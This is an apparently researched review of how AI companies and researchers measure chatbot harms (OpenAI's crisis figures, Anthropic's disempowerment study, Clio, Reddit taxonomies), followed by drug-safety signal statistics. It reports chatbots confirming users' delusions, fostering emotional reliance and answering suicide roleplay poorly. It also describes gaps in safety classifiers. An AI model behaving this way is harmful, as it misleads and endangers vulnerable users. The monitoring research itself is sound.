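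OpenAI pointed out that these failure rates don't apply to ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* nevertheless reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure matches the October model's failure rate on the difficult suicide and self-harm tests, which cover more than referrals to helplines. The rate in ordinary use could be much lower, but OpenAI published only the relative improvement, a 65% drop. That could be a drop from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, so nobody outside the company can work out how many people in crisis received a bad response.

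The clinicians rated more than 1,800 responses and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If they approved half of the responses, kappa would be about 0.42 to 0.54. If they approved 80%, it would be only about 0.09 to 0.28. The prevalence estimates depend on a different judgment, whether a user shows signs of a crisis at all, and OpenAI gave no agreement figure for it.

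### Objections and later figures

Futurism, citing Wired, objected that OpenAI relied on its own benchmarks. Raicu, in *About Chatbot Psychosis*, quoted an earlier warning from Steven Adler, a former leader of safety projects at OpenAI, that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good. Both objections seem stronger against the claimed improvements than against the prevalence figures, since reporting that a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning does not make OpenAI look good.

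Independent testing has since answered part of the first objection. In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. It found that newer models respond much better to obvious crises but still sometimes respond poorly to creative writing and roleplay about suicide. But simulated conversations can't show how common such crises are.

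Platformer also pointed out that nobody knows how far chatbots cause or worsen these conditions. Many people had them before using ChatGPT. OpenAI's figures count users who show signs of distress, so even an accurate count wouldn't measure how many people ChatGPT had harmed.

There was also no earlier count to compare with. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, OpenAI's investigators had been looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

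Platformer hoped for new prevalence figures within six months to a year, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a new total of 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. By September, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 shares still held, at least 700,000 users a week would show signs of psychosis or mania and at least 1.5 million would show signs of suicidal planning, but the shares may have changed. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, mainly gives figures on time and usage, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026).

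Others repeat the old estimate with fewer caveats. Bentley (2026) writes that roughly 1.2 million weekly users indicate a suicide plan or intent, where OpenAI wrote "potential" planning or intent. A study of public chatbot conversations, summarised by epocrates (2026), calls for standardised reporting that would let outsiders compare chatbots and track changes over time.

### Messages, conversations, users and weeks

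Standardised reporting would have to specify whether to count users or messages. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is seven times as high for users (0.07%) as for messages (0.01%), because one such message is enough to count a user for the whole week. If the average user sends 20 messages a week, these figures imply about three such messages per affected user. This estimate is rough because 0.01% could be rounded from anything between 0.005% and 0.015%.

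The length of the counting period matters just as much. Suppose the same people use ChatGPT every week for a year, and 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning in any given week. The yearly figure is also 0.15% if they are the same people each week, but about 7.5% if each week's cases are independent of the last. Platformer mentions that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure covers a year and the 0.15% covers a week, and they measure different things in different age groups, so the gap between them doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are far less troubled.

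False alarms add up in the same way. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless messages, someone who sends 20 messages a week has a 0.2% chance of at least one false flag, which is higher than any of OpenAI's three user figures. Someone who sends 500 messages has a 4.9% chance, so a count of flagged users would include too many heavy users. False alarms probably cluster in certain users' chats, such as those of a novelist writing about suicide, which would lower the number of users affected. A company can avoid much of this problem by having people review a sample of flagged users instead of relying on the flags.

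Counting harmful messages one at a time can also miss harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request may look ordinary on its own but worrying after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. A classifier that reads one message at a time would miss such a case even if it judged each message accurately on its own.

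Counting conversations has a different drawback, which is that a single question gets the same weight as a conversation that goes on for days. If the average conversation has five exchanges and a harmful one has 50, a harm found in 0.1% of conversations accounts for about 1% of all exchanges.

### A count at Anthropic

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted conversations with Anthropic's Claude and published far more about their method than OpenAI did. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, replaces the user's moral judgment with Claude's, or leads to actions that don't reflect the user's values. They measured risk rather than actual harm because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next.

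The sample was 1,499,397 random consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, it is mild if Claude fails to correct a mistaken statistic and severe if Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot.

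Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as a user in acute crisis. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't reflect their values, such as sending a message written by Claude and regretting it.

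The 0.076% and OpenAI's 0.07% for psychosis or mania measure different things, and their similarity is a coincidence. OpenAI counted users in a week and looked for symptoms, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations and judged what Claude's replies might do to the user. If everyone had five conversations a week and no user had more than one severe case, 0.076% of conversations would correspond to 0.38% of users that week.

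### How far the validation goes

Sharma and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.045% to 0.052% for users who adopted or acted on false beliefs. With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small, but the interval doesn't account for classifier errors, which could matter much more.

To check Opus, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and was within one level on 96%. That is reasonable agreement on a four-level scale, but it is little evidence of how accurately Opus measures rates below one in a thousand. The 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations, or 1% of the 110,233 that Opus rated. If Opus had wrongly rated just 0.5% of the 110,233 as severe, about half of the 1,140 would be false alarms. Fifty conversations are too few to rule this out, since even with no errors on them, Opus could have a false positive rate of up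 to about 6%. The test conversations also don't represent ordinary traffic, because they were drawn from those that users had chosen to rate, with extra severe cases added.

The results include some false alarms. One scale measured whether users treated Claude as an authority over them, but the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was the reverse, with users demanding that Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. The summaries of severe belief distortion do describe recognisable problems, such as Claude repeatedly confirming that a user was the target of a conspiracy. False alarms are therefore unlikely to account for the whole figure, although a language model wrote the summaries and the researchers found that they weren't always faithful to the conversations.

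Missed cases are a smaller problem, as far as the tests show. In a test on 5,000 conversations, Haiku removed 11.7% of the ones that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for disempowerment potential. Correcting for that loss would raise 0.076% to about 0.086%. However, the test treats Opus's ratings as correct, so it can't detect harm that both models miss.

The threshold for "severe" has a larger effect. At least 7,200 conversations, about 0.48% of the sample, had moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs. That is six times the rate for severe potential alone. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture rather than precise estimates, which seems right. The figures are good evidence that such conversations occur at Anthropic's scale, but the true severe rate could easily be half the published one.

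### Why trends are hard to read

An overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up roughly 40% of traffic. If more programmers start using Claude, the overall rate will fall even if conversations about relationships become no safer.

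Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common, especially after May 2025. The mix of topics had shifted towards riskier ones, but rates also rose within those topics, so the shift can't explain the whole increase. The increase might still come from a change in who leaves ratings. As Claude gets better at routine tasks, for example, fewer people may rate it to complain about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of those rated.

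In the same data, users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They also did so when they had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't realise the beliefs were false. A count based on complaints would miss many of these cases.

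## How are harms found that no category names yet?

OpenAI and Anthropic could count distress and disempowerment only because someone had first defined them. Guard models, too, can assign only the categories on their list. When a message contains a harm that isn't listed, the guard model either lets it through or assigns it to an existing category. The second outcome stops the message, but the new harm adds only a few cases to that category's total, so nobody is likely to notice it. A model like gpt-oss-safeguard can use new definitions, but someone still has to write them.

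Experts who list harms in advance tend to neglect some common ones. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared 2,863 risks from developers' documentation and 967 from research frameworks with 869 incidents reported in the news. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but both lists underrepresented them. News coverage probably favors dramatic misuse, which would exaggerate the gap. These harms already had names, and unnamed harms are even easier to overlook.

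### Annotators who can answer "Other"

The simplest remedy is to let annotators say that no category fits. NVIDIA did this for AEGIS 2.0, the taxonomy that Singh and colleagues later extended. Its 12 annotators worked with 12 core categories, such as violence, threats and privacy (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025). They could also choose "Safe", "Needs Caution" for ambiguous text, or "Other". Annotators who chose "Other" either picked from a list of hazards not yet in the taxonomy or described the hazard in their own words, with an explanation. At least three people labeled each of about 29,000 items, producing 86,736 annotations.

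The researchers then merged the descriptions into nine finer categories:

- illegal activity
- immoral or unethical content
- unauthorised advice
- political content, misinformation and conspiracy theories
- fraud and deception
- copyright, trademark and plagiarism
- high-risk government decision-making
- malware
- manipulation

Most of these were new to the taxonomy but already known in the field. WildGuardMix, the dataset used to test LEG, already had topics for copyright, fraud, disinformation and cyberattacks. Some of the nine may have come from the prepared list of hazards rather than the annotators' own observations. "Illegal activity" and "immoral or unethical content" are so broad that they give an operator little more information than "Other" does.

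The finer list also did little to improve detection. Adding the nine names to the guard model's instructions raised its average F1 for telling safe from unsafe from 0.787 to 0.803. But once the training data included examples of assistants refusing harmful requests, the model scored 0.808 with the finer list and 0.813 with the shorter one. The main benefit is probably that operators learn what kind of harm they are dealing with, which these scores don't measure.

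With the shorter list, the model learned to answer "Other" for all nine hazards. Developers can therefore train a guard model to report that something falls outside its categories. But this model learned to do so from those nine hazards, and it might not answer "Other" for a kind of harm that wasn't in its training.

A new harm can also get lost during labeling. The instructions told annotators to choose "Needs Caution" if they weren't sure whether a text was toxic, and many people would be unsure about an unfamiliar harm. "Needs Caution" was the winning label on 3,840 items, and Ghosh and colleagues counted all of them as safe in training. If only one of the three annotators recognised a new harm, the other two could also outvote them.

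Annotators also see only the text that researchers give them. The prompts for AEGIS 2.0 came from existing collections, several of them built to test or provoke AI systems. A harm that develops over weeks of friendly conversation, such as emotional reliance, would rarely appear in them.

### Grouping conversations by content

To find such harms, a company has to look at real traffic without deciding in advance what to look for. Anthropic built a system called Clio for this. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

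1. A small language model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user asked for, and leaves out private details.
2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into k clusters. It assigns each one to the nearest of k centers, moves each center to the average of its members, and repeats this until the clusters settle. Analysts choose k, which can run to many thousands.
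4. A larger language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and a description. Clio then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy from broad to narrow.
5. Analysts browse the clusters on a map, which they can color by features such as growth or the share of requests that Claude refused, and investigate any that look suspicious.

In a run on public chatbot conversations, a question about adding a father to a Minecraft mod was grouped under "Assist with video game development, from coding to creative design". Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

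To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the right topic, while random guessing would place 5% correctly. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, it placed 84% correctly. Some of that drop may come from the test data, because the harmful topics overlapped and Claude was reluctant to write about them.

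These figures are weak evidence that Clio can discover a new harm. Clio formed its own clusters, but the researchers then gave it the names of the true topics to match to those clusters. The topics also averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so none was rare.

The researchers also checked 200 summaries by hand and found 96% accurate. Most errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the user's requests. It usually kept the more harmful ones, but it can do this only for harms it recognises.

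In real traffic, Clio was most useful for patterns that no single conversation would reveal. In one large cluster, many accounts requested search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless, but staff investigated and found a coordinated network producing spam, which they removed. They also removed accounts that used an identical elaborate prompt to get sexual roleplay, and others that were reselling access to Claude. All of these were hidden violations of rules Anthropic already had, rather than new kinds of harm.

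Clio can also show where existing classifiers fail. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, then compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. This comparison can reveal a harm that the classifiers miss only if Claude recognises it.

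### Why the rarest harms form no cluster

Clio normally discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, because a description of a very small cluster could identify the people in it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of such a minimum. The table shows how many conversations with a given harm a random sample would contain on average.

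| Conversations in the sample | Harm in 1 of 1,000 | Harm in 1 of 10,000 | Harm in 1 of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

If a cluster must contain at least 50 conversations to be visible, a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations has almost no chance of forming a visible cluster in a sample of 100,000, which would contain only about 10 such conversations. A sample of a million would contain about 100, and at least half of them would still have to land in the same cluster.

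Removing the minimum doesn't solve the problem. When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it drops the minimum and lets a few authorized staff trace results back to accounts. Tamkin and colleagues still say Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. One reason is that k-means assigns every conversation to some cluster. If it groups 10 harmful conversations with 90 ordinary ones on a similar subject, the cluster's title will probably describe the ordinary ones.

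Analysts are more likely to find an unnamed harm if they first narrow the sample to one topic. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic used Claude to select conversations about politics and voting, then ran Clio only on those. If a harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations overall, but only within a topic that makes up 1% of traffic, it occurs in 1 of 100 conversations on that topic. But analysts have to guess the right topic. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaign work that its rules already prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

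Researchers have since used Clio to study education, the economy and health. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights and in August 2026 presented a pilot program that lets outside researchers run studies on Claude usage data. Annamalai and colleagues warn that minimum cluster sizes and similar safeguards do not guarantee privacy. If outside researchers have to work with the minimum cluster size in place, they will be less able than Anthropic's safety staff to find rare harms.

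### Reading what people post about AI

Some harms barely show up in a company's own data. For example, someone whose face appears in a fake intimate image may never have used the program that made it. *Move Fast and Mend Things*, by Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), therefore looks for harms in what people write on Reddit.

The researchers collected 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A Gemini model selected 575,000 that seemed to describe AI harms and summarised each one. The researchers then built a taxonomy in three stages, without giving the model any existing list of harms:

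1. The model extracted short concepts from each summary, such as "API token leaks", for a total of 1.6 million.
2. It merged these in batches of 200, removing duplicates and different wordings of the same idea, until about 43,000 remained.
3. It received the 20,000 concepts that occurred in the most posts and organised them into a two-level taxonomy with 12 categories and 47 subcategories.

The whole project cost about $3,500 in computing. It found many things that few people would call harm. The largest category, user frustration, applied to 45% of posts, many of them routine complaints about products.

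The selection step also missed more posts about AI harms than the reported recall of 97% suggests. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts the model had selected and 50 it had rejected. Their figures imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. But the model rejected about nine times as many posts as it selected. If 2% of all rejected posts were about AI harms, as in the sample, the model missed around 100,000 and its recall was about 80%. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single missed post.

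To see what the taxonomy left out, two researchers compared it with the MIT AI Risk Repository's list of 24 kinds of risk, compiled from expert frameworks. The Reddit taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and did not cover three: concentration of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Weapons were only partly covered, because the taxonomy included cyberattacks but not weapons development. The dataset contained some posts on the missing subjects, but too few for them to be included in the taxonomy. The method keeps only the 20,000 most common concepts, so it discards rare harms much as Clio's minimum does.

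The Reddit taxonomy includes grief over the loss of an AI companion, which Rowe and colleagues found in none of the expert taxonomies they reviewed. About 8,500 posts fell into this category, with surges in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently.

The first surge came about two months before OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests, so Reddit could have provided an early warning. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible within days. But they built the taxonomy only after the full 18 months, using data that included both surges, so they haven't shown that the method would have identified this grief as a separate harm in August 2025.

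Searching Reddit can miss harms too. Its users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. Rowe and colleagues also chose the communities with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, so they could miss a harm that people discuss mainly in a forum for parents or patients. People planning an attack are unlikely to post about it, and people who don't realise that a chatbot has misled them can't report it. If such a harm is also rare, annotators, Clio and a Reddit search could all easily miss it. Incident databases probably would too, since they mostly collect news reports.

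### From a group of cases to a category

Before a guard model can use a cluster or a set of similar complaints as a category, someone has to read the cases and decide whether they share a harm or only a subject. Clio usually groups conversations by what the user asked for, so a cluster about relationship advice may contain both good advice and emotional reliance.

The next step is to define where the category ends. Rowe and colleagues had the model describe each subcategory's causes, its effects on people and how it differs from similar harms. Their definition of companion grief separates it from ordinary data loss by requiring a psychological attachment to the AI. Yet one post they quote under this heading is from a user who doesn't want an AI friend and simply misses the old model's tone. Labeling instructions have to settle such cases, or two careful annotators will label them differently.

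Ghosh and colleagues wrote their definitions as lists of what is and isn't allowed, with sample violations. Under "financial advice", an assistant may explain investing in general terms but may not recommend investments for a particular person's situation. One sample violation is advice to put all of one's money into Dogecoin, a cryptocurrency. Like Sangfor's harmless conversations about gambling, the permitted cases are meant to keep a guard model from flagging every mention of a topic.

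Ghosh and colleagues used definitions like this to test a guard model on four categories absent from its training taxonomy. Its F1 ranged from 0.75 for financial advice to 0.94 for medical advice. They had generated the test prompts to either break or follow the written rules, so real messages would probably be harder to judge.

People should also test the instructions before anyone labels a large dataset. Rowe and colleagues tested their instructions for describing posts on 200 examples, examined the errors and revised the wording, and did this three times. When two of them later checked whether the model had put posts in the right categories, they agreed only 72% of the time, partly because the posts were vague and the harms overlapped.

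If only a few cases exist, developers can generate more. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht et al., 2025) started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot had contributed to severe outcomes such as psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what happened to the person, then wrote 120 variations of each with people of different ages, genders and incomes. The researchers ran the resulting 2,160 scenarios on four language models. A smaller model judged that 51,693 of the replies made the situation worse, and k-means clustering grouped these into 15 patterns of failure.

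Those patterns could serve as draft subcategories, but all 2,160 scenarios come from the same 18 cases and may not include other ways chatbots cause harm. The smaller model also judged each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could miss harm that builds gradually.

A newly defined category is worth applying to old data as well as new. Otherwise the count starts only when someone names the harm, and a later rise may only mean that people have started looking for it. Rowe and colleagues classified all 575,000 posts under their finished taxonomy, which let them trace companion grief back to January 2025. Building the taxonomy and classifying the posts cost $127.

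## How do drug regulators spot a rare side effect in voluntary reports?

The Reddit users who wrote about losing an AI companion described a harm that nobody had asked them about. Drug regulators have collected unsolicited reports like these since the 1960s. Patients, doctors and drug companies report illnesses that a medicine may have caused, and regulators use statistics to find drugs and illnesses that appear together in these reports unusually often. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harm.

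### Why trials miss rare reactions

Most trials are too small to detect a rare reaction. If a drug causes liver failure in 1 of 10,000 patients, there is a 74% chance that a trial in which 3,000 people take it will have no cases. By the rule of three, about 30,000 people would have to take the drug for a 95% chance of at least one case.

One case may be weak evidence that a drug caused an illness, because most illnesses have other causes. If 1 in 10,000 people would develop the illness anyway and the drug doubles that rate, a trial would need about 235,000 people on the drug and as many without it to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

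Trials are limited in duration and scope as well as size, and their participants may not reflect the variety of patients who later take the drug (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*). Birth defects from thalidomide in Europe and elsewhere, and liver injury from the antifungal drug ketoconazole in the United States, came to light only after the drugs went on sale (Huang and Chakraborty, 2026, *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection*).

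### What a report contains

A spontaneous report is a voluntary report of suspected harm. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) asks people to report a side effect even if it is unclear whether the medicine caused it (*Reporting suspected side effects*, 2026). Drug companies, however, must pass on the reports they receive.

*Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes the files that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes. The files list the patient's age, sex and weight, the drugs taken, the reactions, the outcome, the type of person who made the report, the dates of treatment and the condition that the drug was meant to treat. Staff translate each reaction into a standard term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary, so that different descriptions of the same illness are counted together.

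Many reports are incomplete. Lin and colleagues collected 1,879 reports on finerenone, a recent kidney drug, and found that 49% lacked the patient's age and 93% lacked the weight. The same case can also appear in several versions of a report, so the researchers kept only the latest one. The public files leave out the written account of what happened, which can contain private information, so outside researchers can't easily read about the cases they count.

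A single report that names three drugs and four reactions counts toward 12 drug–reaction pairs, even though the patient may have had one illness with one cause. Lin and colleagues reduced this overcounting by including only the drug that the reporter considered the main suspect.

### Who collects the reports

Three databases supply most of the data for published research.

| Database | Run by | Start year | What the public can see |
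|---|---|---|---|
| FAERS, now part of AEMS | FDA | 1998, under an earlier name | Individual reports without the written accounts |
| EudraVigilance | EMA | 2001 | Totals for each drug and reaction |
| VigiBase | Uppsala Monitoring Centre, for the World Health Organization | 1968 | Totals for each drug and reaction |

VigiBase is the largest database of side-effect reports, with over 40 million from more than 180 members of the World Health Organization's monitoring programme. It includes reports from FAERS and EudraVigilance, so a pattern that appears in both VigiBase and FAERS may come partly from the same patients.

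On March 11, 2026, the FDA moved data from the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) to the new Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. In its launch announcement, the FDA said it had been processing about six million reports a year in seven separate databases. AEMS started with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food, and the agency planned to add medical devices, human food and tobacco products by the end of May. It also promised to publish reports in real time instead of every quarter, which makes the data available sooner but doesn't change what they contain. Most published research uses data from before the move and refers to FAERS.

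### Counting in a two-by-two table

None of these databases records how many people took a drug without any trouble, so researchers compare reports with other reports. For one drug and one event (a suspected reaction), they sort every report by whether it names the drug and whether it names the event. Suppose a database has 100,000 reports, of which 400 name the drug, 208 name the event and 8 name both.

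| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 8 (a) | 392 (b) | 400 |
| Other drugs | 200 (c) | 99,400 (d) | 99,600 |
| Total | 208 | 99,792 | 100,000 |

If the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other, the event would appear in about the same share of the drug's reports as of all reports, which is 0.208%. That gives the expected count:

expected count = (a + b) × (a + c) / (a + b + c + d) = 400 × 208 / 100,000 = 0.83

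The database has eight such reports, 9.6 times as many as expected. This excess is called disproportionality, and two other measures of it are in common use. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the event's share of the drug's reports with its share of all other reports:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 2.0% / 0.2% = 10.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

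ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (8 / 392) / (200 / 99,400) = 10.1

The ROR and PRR are close because the event makes up a small part of the drug's reports. If it made up half of them, the ROR would be about twice the PRR. Tan and colleagues instead define the PRR as the drug's share of the event's reports divided by its share of other reports. That gives 9.8 here, so the choice of definition makes little difference.

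A high ratio can arise by chance, so researchers set thresholds. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual ones. A pair counts as a statistical signal if its PRR is at least 2, its chi-squared statistic is at least 4 and at least three reports name both the drug and the event. Chi-squared measures how far the counts in the table's four cells are from those expected if the drug and the event were unrelated. A value of 4 is just past the conventional 5% significance level. The example's chi-squared is 54, well above the threshold.

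For the ROR, the usual rule is that the lower end of its 95% confidence interval must be above 1, again with at least three reports. The interval is:

exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)]

In the example, the interval runs from 5.0 to 20.7. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the eight joint reports, because their term, 1/8, makes up 94% of the sum under the square root. A million more reports on other drugs would barely narrow the interval, much as adding harmless messages to a test set does not improve an estimate of recall.

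However, rarity helps in one respect, because a few extra reports of a rare illness are easier to notice. Suppose a drug has 400 reports, and heart attacks appear in 5% of all reports. About 20 of the drug's reports would mention a heart attack even if the drug caused none. If the drug causes eight more, the total is 28, only 1.4 times the expected number, and none of the limits above would flag it except perhaps by luck. Eight extra reports of an illness that people hardly ever report would stand out at once. For this reason, Cutroneo and colleagues consider these databases the best source for rare, serious events that are often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart rhythm.

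### One report and a ratio of 48

Ratios become unreliable when the expected count is tiny. Suppose another drug in the same database has only ten reports, and one of them names the event. The expected count is 10 × 208 / 100,000, or about 0.02, so one report gives a ratio of 48. The chance of at least one report naming the event is about 2% even if the drug is harmless. Large databases contain thousands of drugs and thousands of events. Among a million harmless pairs with this expected count, about 20,000 would have a ratio of 48 or more.

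Shrinkage deals with this by pulling estimates based on few reports towards "no association". A simple version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. The result, on a logarithmic scale, is the information component (IC):

IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

An IC of 0 means that the pair appears as often as expected, and each additional point means a doubling. *Safety of SGLT2 Inhibitors*, a study of diabetes drugs, gives a formula for the lower end of the 95% interval:

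lower limit = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^(−0.5) − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^(−1.5)

A pair counts as a statistical signal if this lower limit is above 0. The table compares the two drugs.

| Measure | Eight joint reports | One joint report |
|---|---|---|
| Expected count | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| Observed / expected | 9.6 | 48 |
| ROR, lower limit | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| Chi-squared | 54 | 11 |
| IC | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| IC, lower limit | 1.5 | −2.3 |

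The ROR's lower limit is higher for the drug with one report. Its formula uses an approximation that works badly for such small counts, and only the separate rule about three reports keeps this pair off the list. The IC ranks the two drugs correctly without that rule. Its lower limit of 1.5 for the first drug means that, on a cautious reading, people report the pair at least 2.8 times as often as expected. The second drug's limit of −2.3 is compatible with no excess.

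The IC effectively has its own minimum number of reports. R Documentation's *ic {pvda}*, the manual page for a free program that calculates it, says the lower limit can't be above 0 unless the observed count exceeds 3. By the formula, though, three reports are enough if the expected count is below about 0.33. Because of shrinkage, one or two reports are never enough, however unusual the event, so a genuine reaction can't be flagged statistically until at least three people have been harmed and reported it. A doctor who reads the first report carefully might recognise it sooner.

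This shrinkage makes little difference when there are many reports. If every count in the first example were 100 times as high, shrinkage would lower the ratio only from 9.62 to 9.56.

### Learning how much to shrink

The 0.5 in the IC is a fixed choice. In 1999 the statistician William DuMouchel proposed estimating the amount of shrinkage from the database itself. Tan and colleagues describe this method, the Gamma-Poisson Shrinker (GPS). It assumes that every drug–event pair has a true ratio, and that the observed count varies by chance around that ratio times the expected count. It also assumes that the true ratios fall into two groups, a large one near 1 and a small one with higher values.

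The method finds the size, average and spread of the two groups that best explain the counts for all the pairs together. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate each pair's probable group and likely true ratio. This is called empirical Bayes because the starting assumptions come from the data.

Suppose the method finds that 90% of pairs belong to a group with an average ratio of 1 and 10% to a group with an average of 5, and that the ratios in the two groups follow gamma distributions with shapes 4 and 1. The pair with eight reports then has a 98% chance of belonging to the higher group, and its estimated ratio is 8.6, only slightly below the raw 9.6. The pair with one report has only a 32% chance, and its estimate falls from 48 to 3.7.

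EB05 is the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding. Researchers generally require an EB05 of at least 2 to call a pair a statistical signal. In this example, EB05 is about 4.2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, so only the first is a signal.

Two groups may be too few, because true signals range from slight to very strong. Some pairs, such as a pill and an injection-site reaction, can also hardly occur, and they fill the database with zeros. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2025), in *Flexible Empirical Bayesian Approaches to Pharmacovigilance*, therefore use the data to determine the number of groups. They mainly aim to estimate how strong each association is and how certain each estimate is, rather than only sort pairs into signals and non-signals. Two pairs might both have an estimated ratio of 1.5, with one interval from 1.05 to 4.95 and the other from 1.45 to 1.65.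 A list of signals would not show that the second estimate is far more certain.

In their 2026 review, Tan and colleagues applied the flexible method to FAERS reports on opioids. The painkiller oxycodone had 3,831 reports of developmental delay where 42 were expected, a raw ratio of 91. The method reduced this to less than 25. Tan and colleagues present the reduction as protection against inflated estimates, but chance can't explain much of a ratio based on 3,831 reports. Adding 0.5 to each count would leave it at 90. The large reduction seems to come from the groups that the method fitted to the other pairs, and it is not clear that the lower ratio is more accurate.

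The limit for flagging a reaction can matter more than the method. In VigiBase data on codeine and ten mental health reactions, the flexible method flagged all ten, while GPS flagged six. Both calculated the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding, but that value had to be above 2 for GPS to flag a reaction and only above 1.001 for the flexible method. The database matters too. Three methods all flagged drug dependence for the opioid pentazocine in VigiBase, but none did in FAERS.

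### Testing thousands of pairs at once

Huang and Chakraborty examined six statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, and 1,491 possible reactions, for a total of 8,946 drug-reaction pairs. If the drugs caused none of these reactions and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the tests would still flag about 450 pairs as signals.

Likelihood-ratio tests address this by calculating, for each pair, how much more probable the observed count is if the true ratio equals the observed one than if it equals 1. In the earlier example, this likelihood ratio is about 56,000 for the drug with eight reports and 18 for the drug with one.

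To judge whether 18 is high, the computer simulates a harmless drug with the same number of reports. It assigns each report to an event at random, in proportion to how common the event is in the whole database, and records the highest likelihood ratio among all the events. Thousands of repetitions show how high this maximum tends to be by chance alone. A real drug-event pair is a signal if its ratio exceeds 95% of the simulated maximums. A drug with ten reports will often have one that names an uncommon event, so a value of 18 would be unremarkable.

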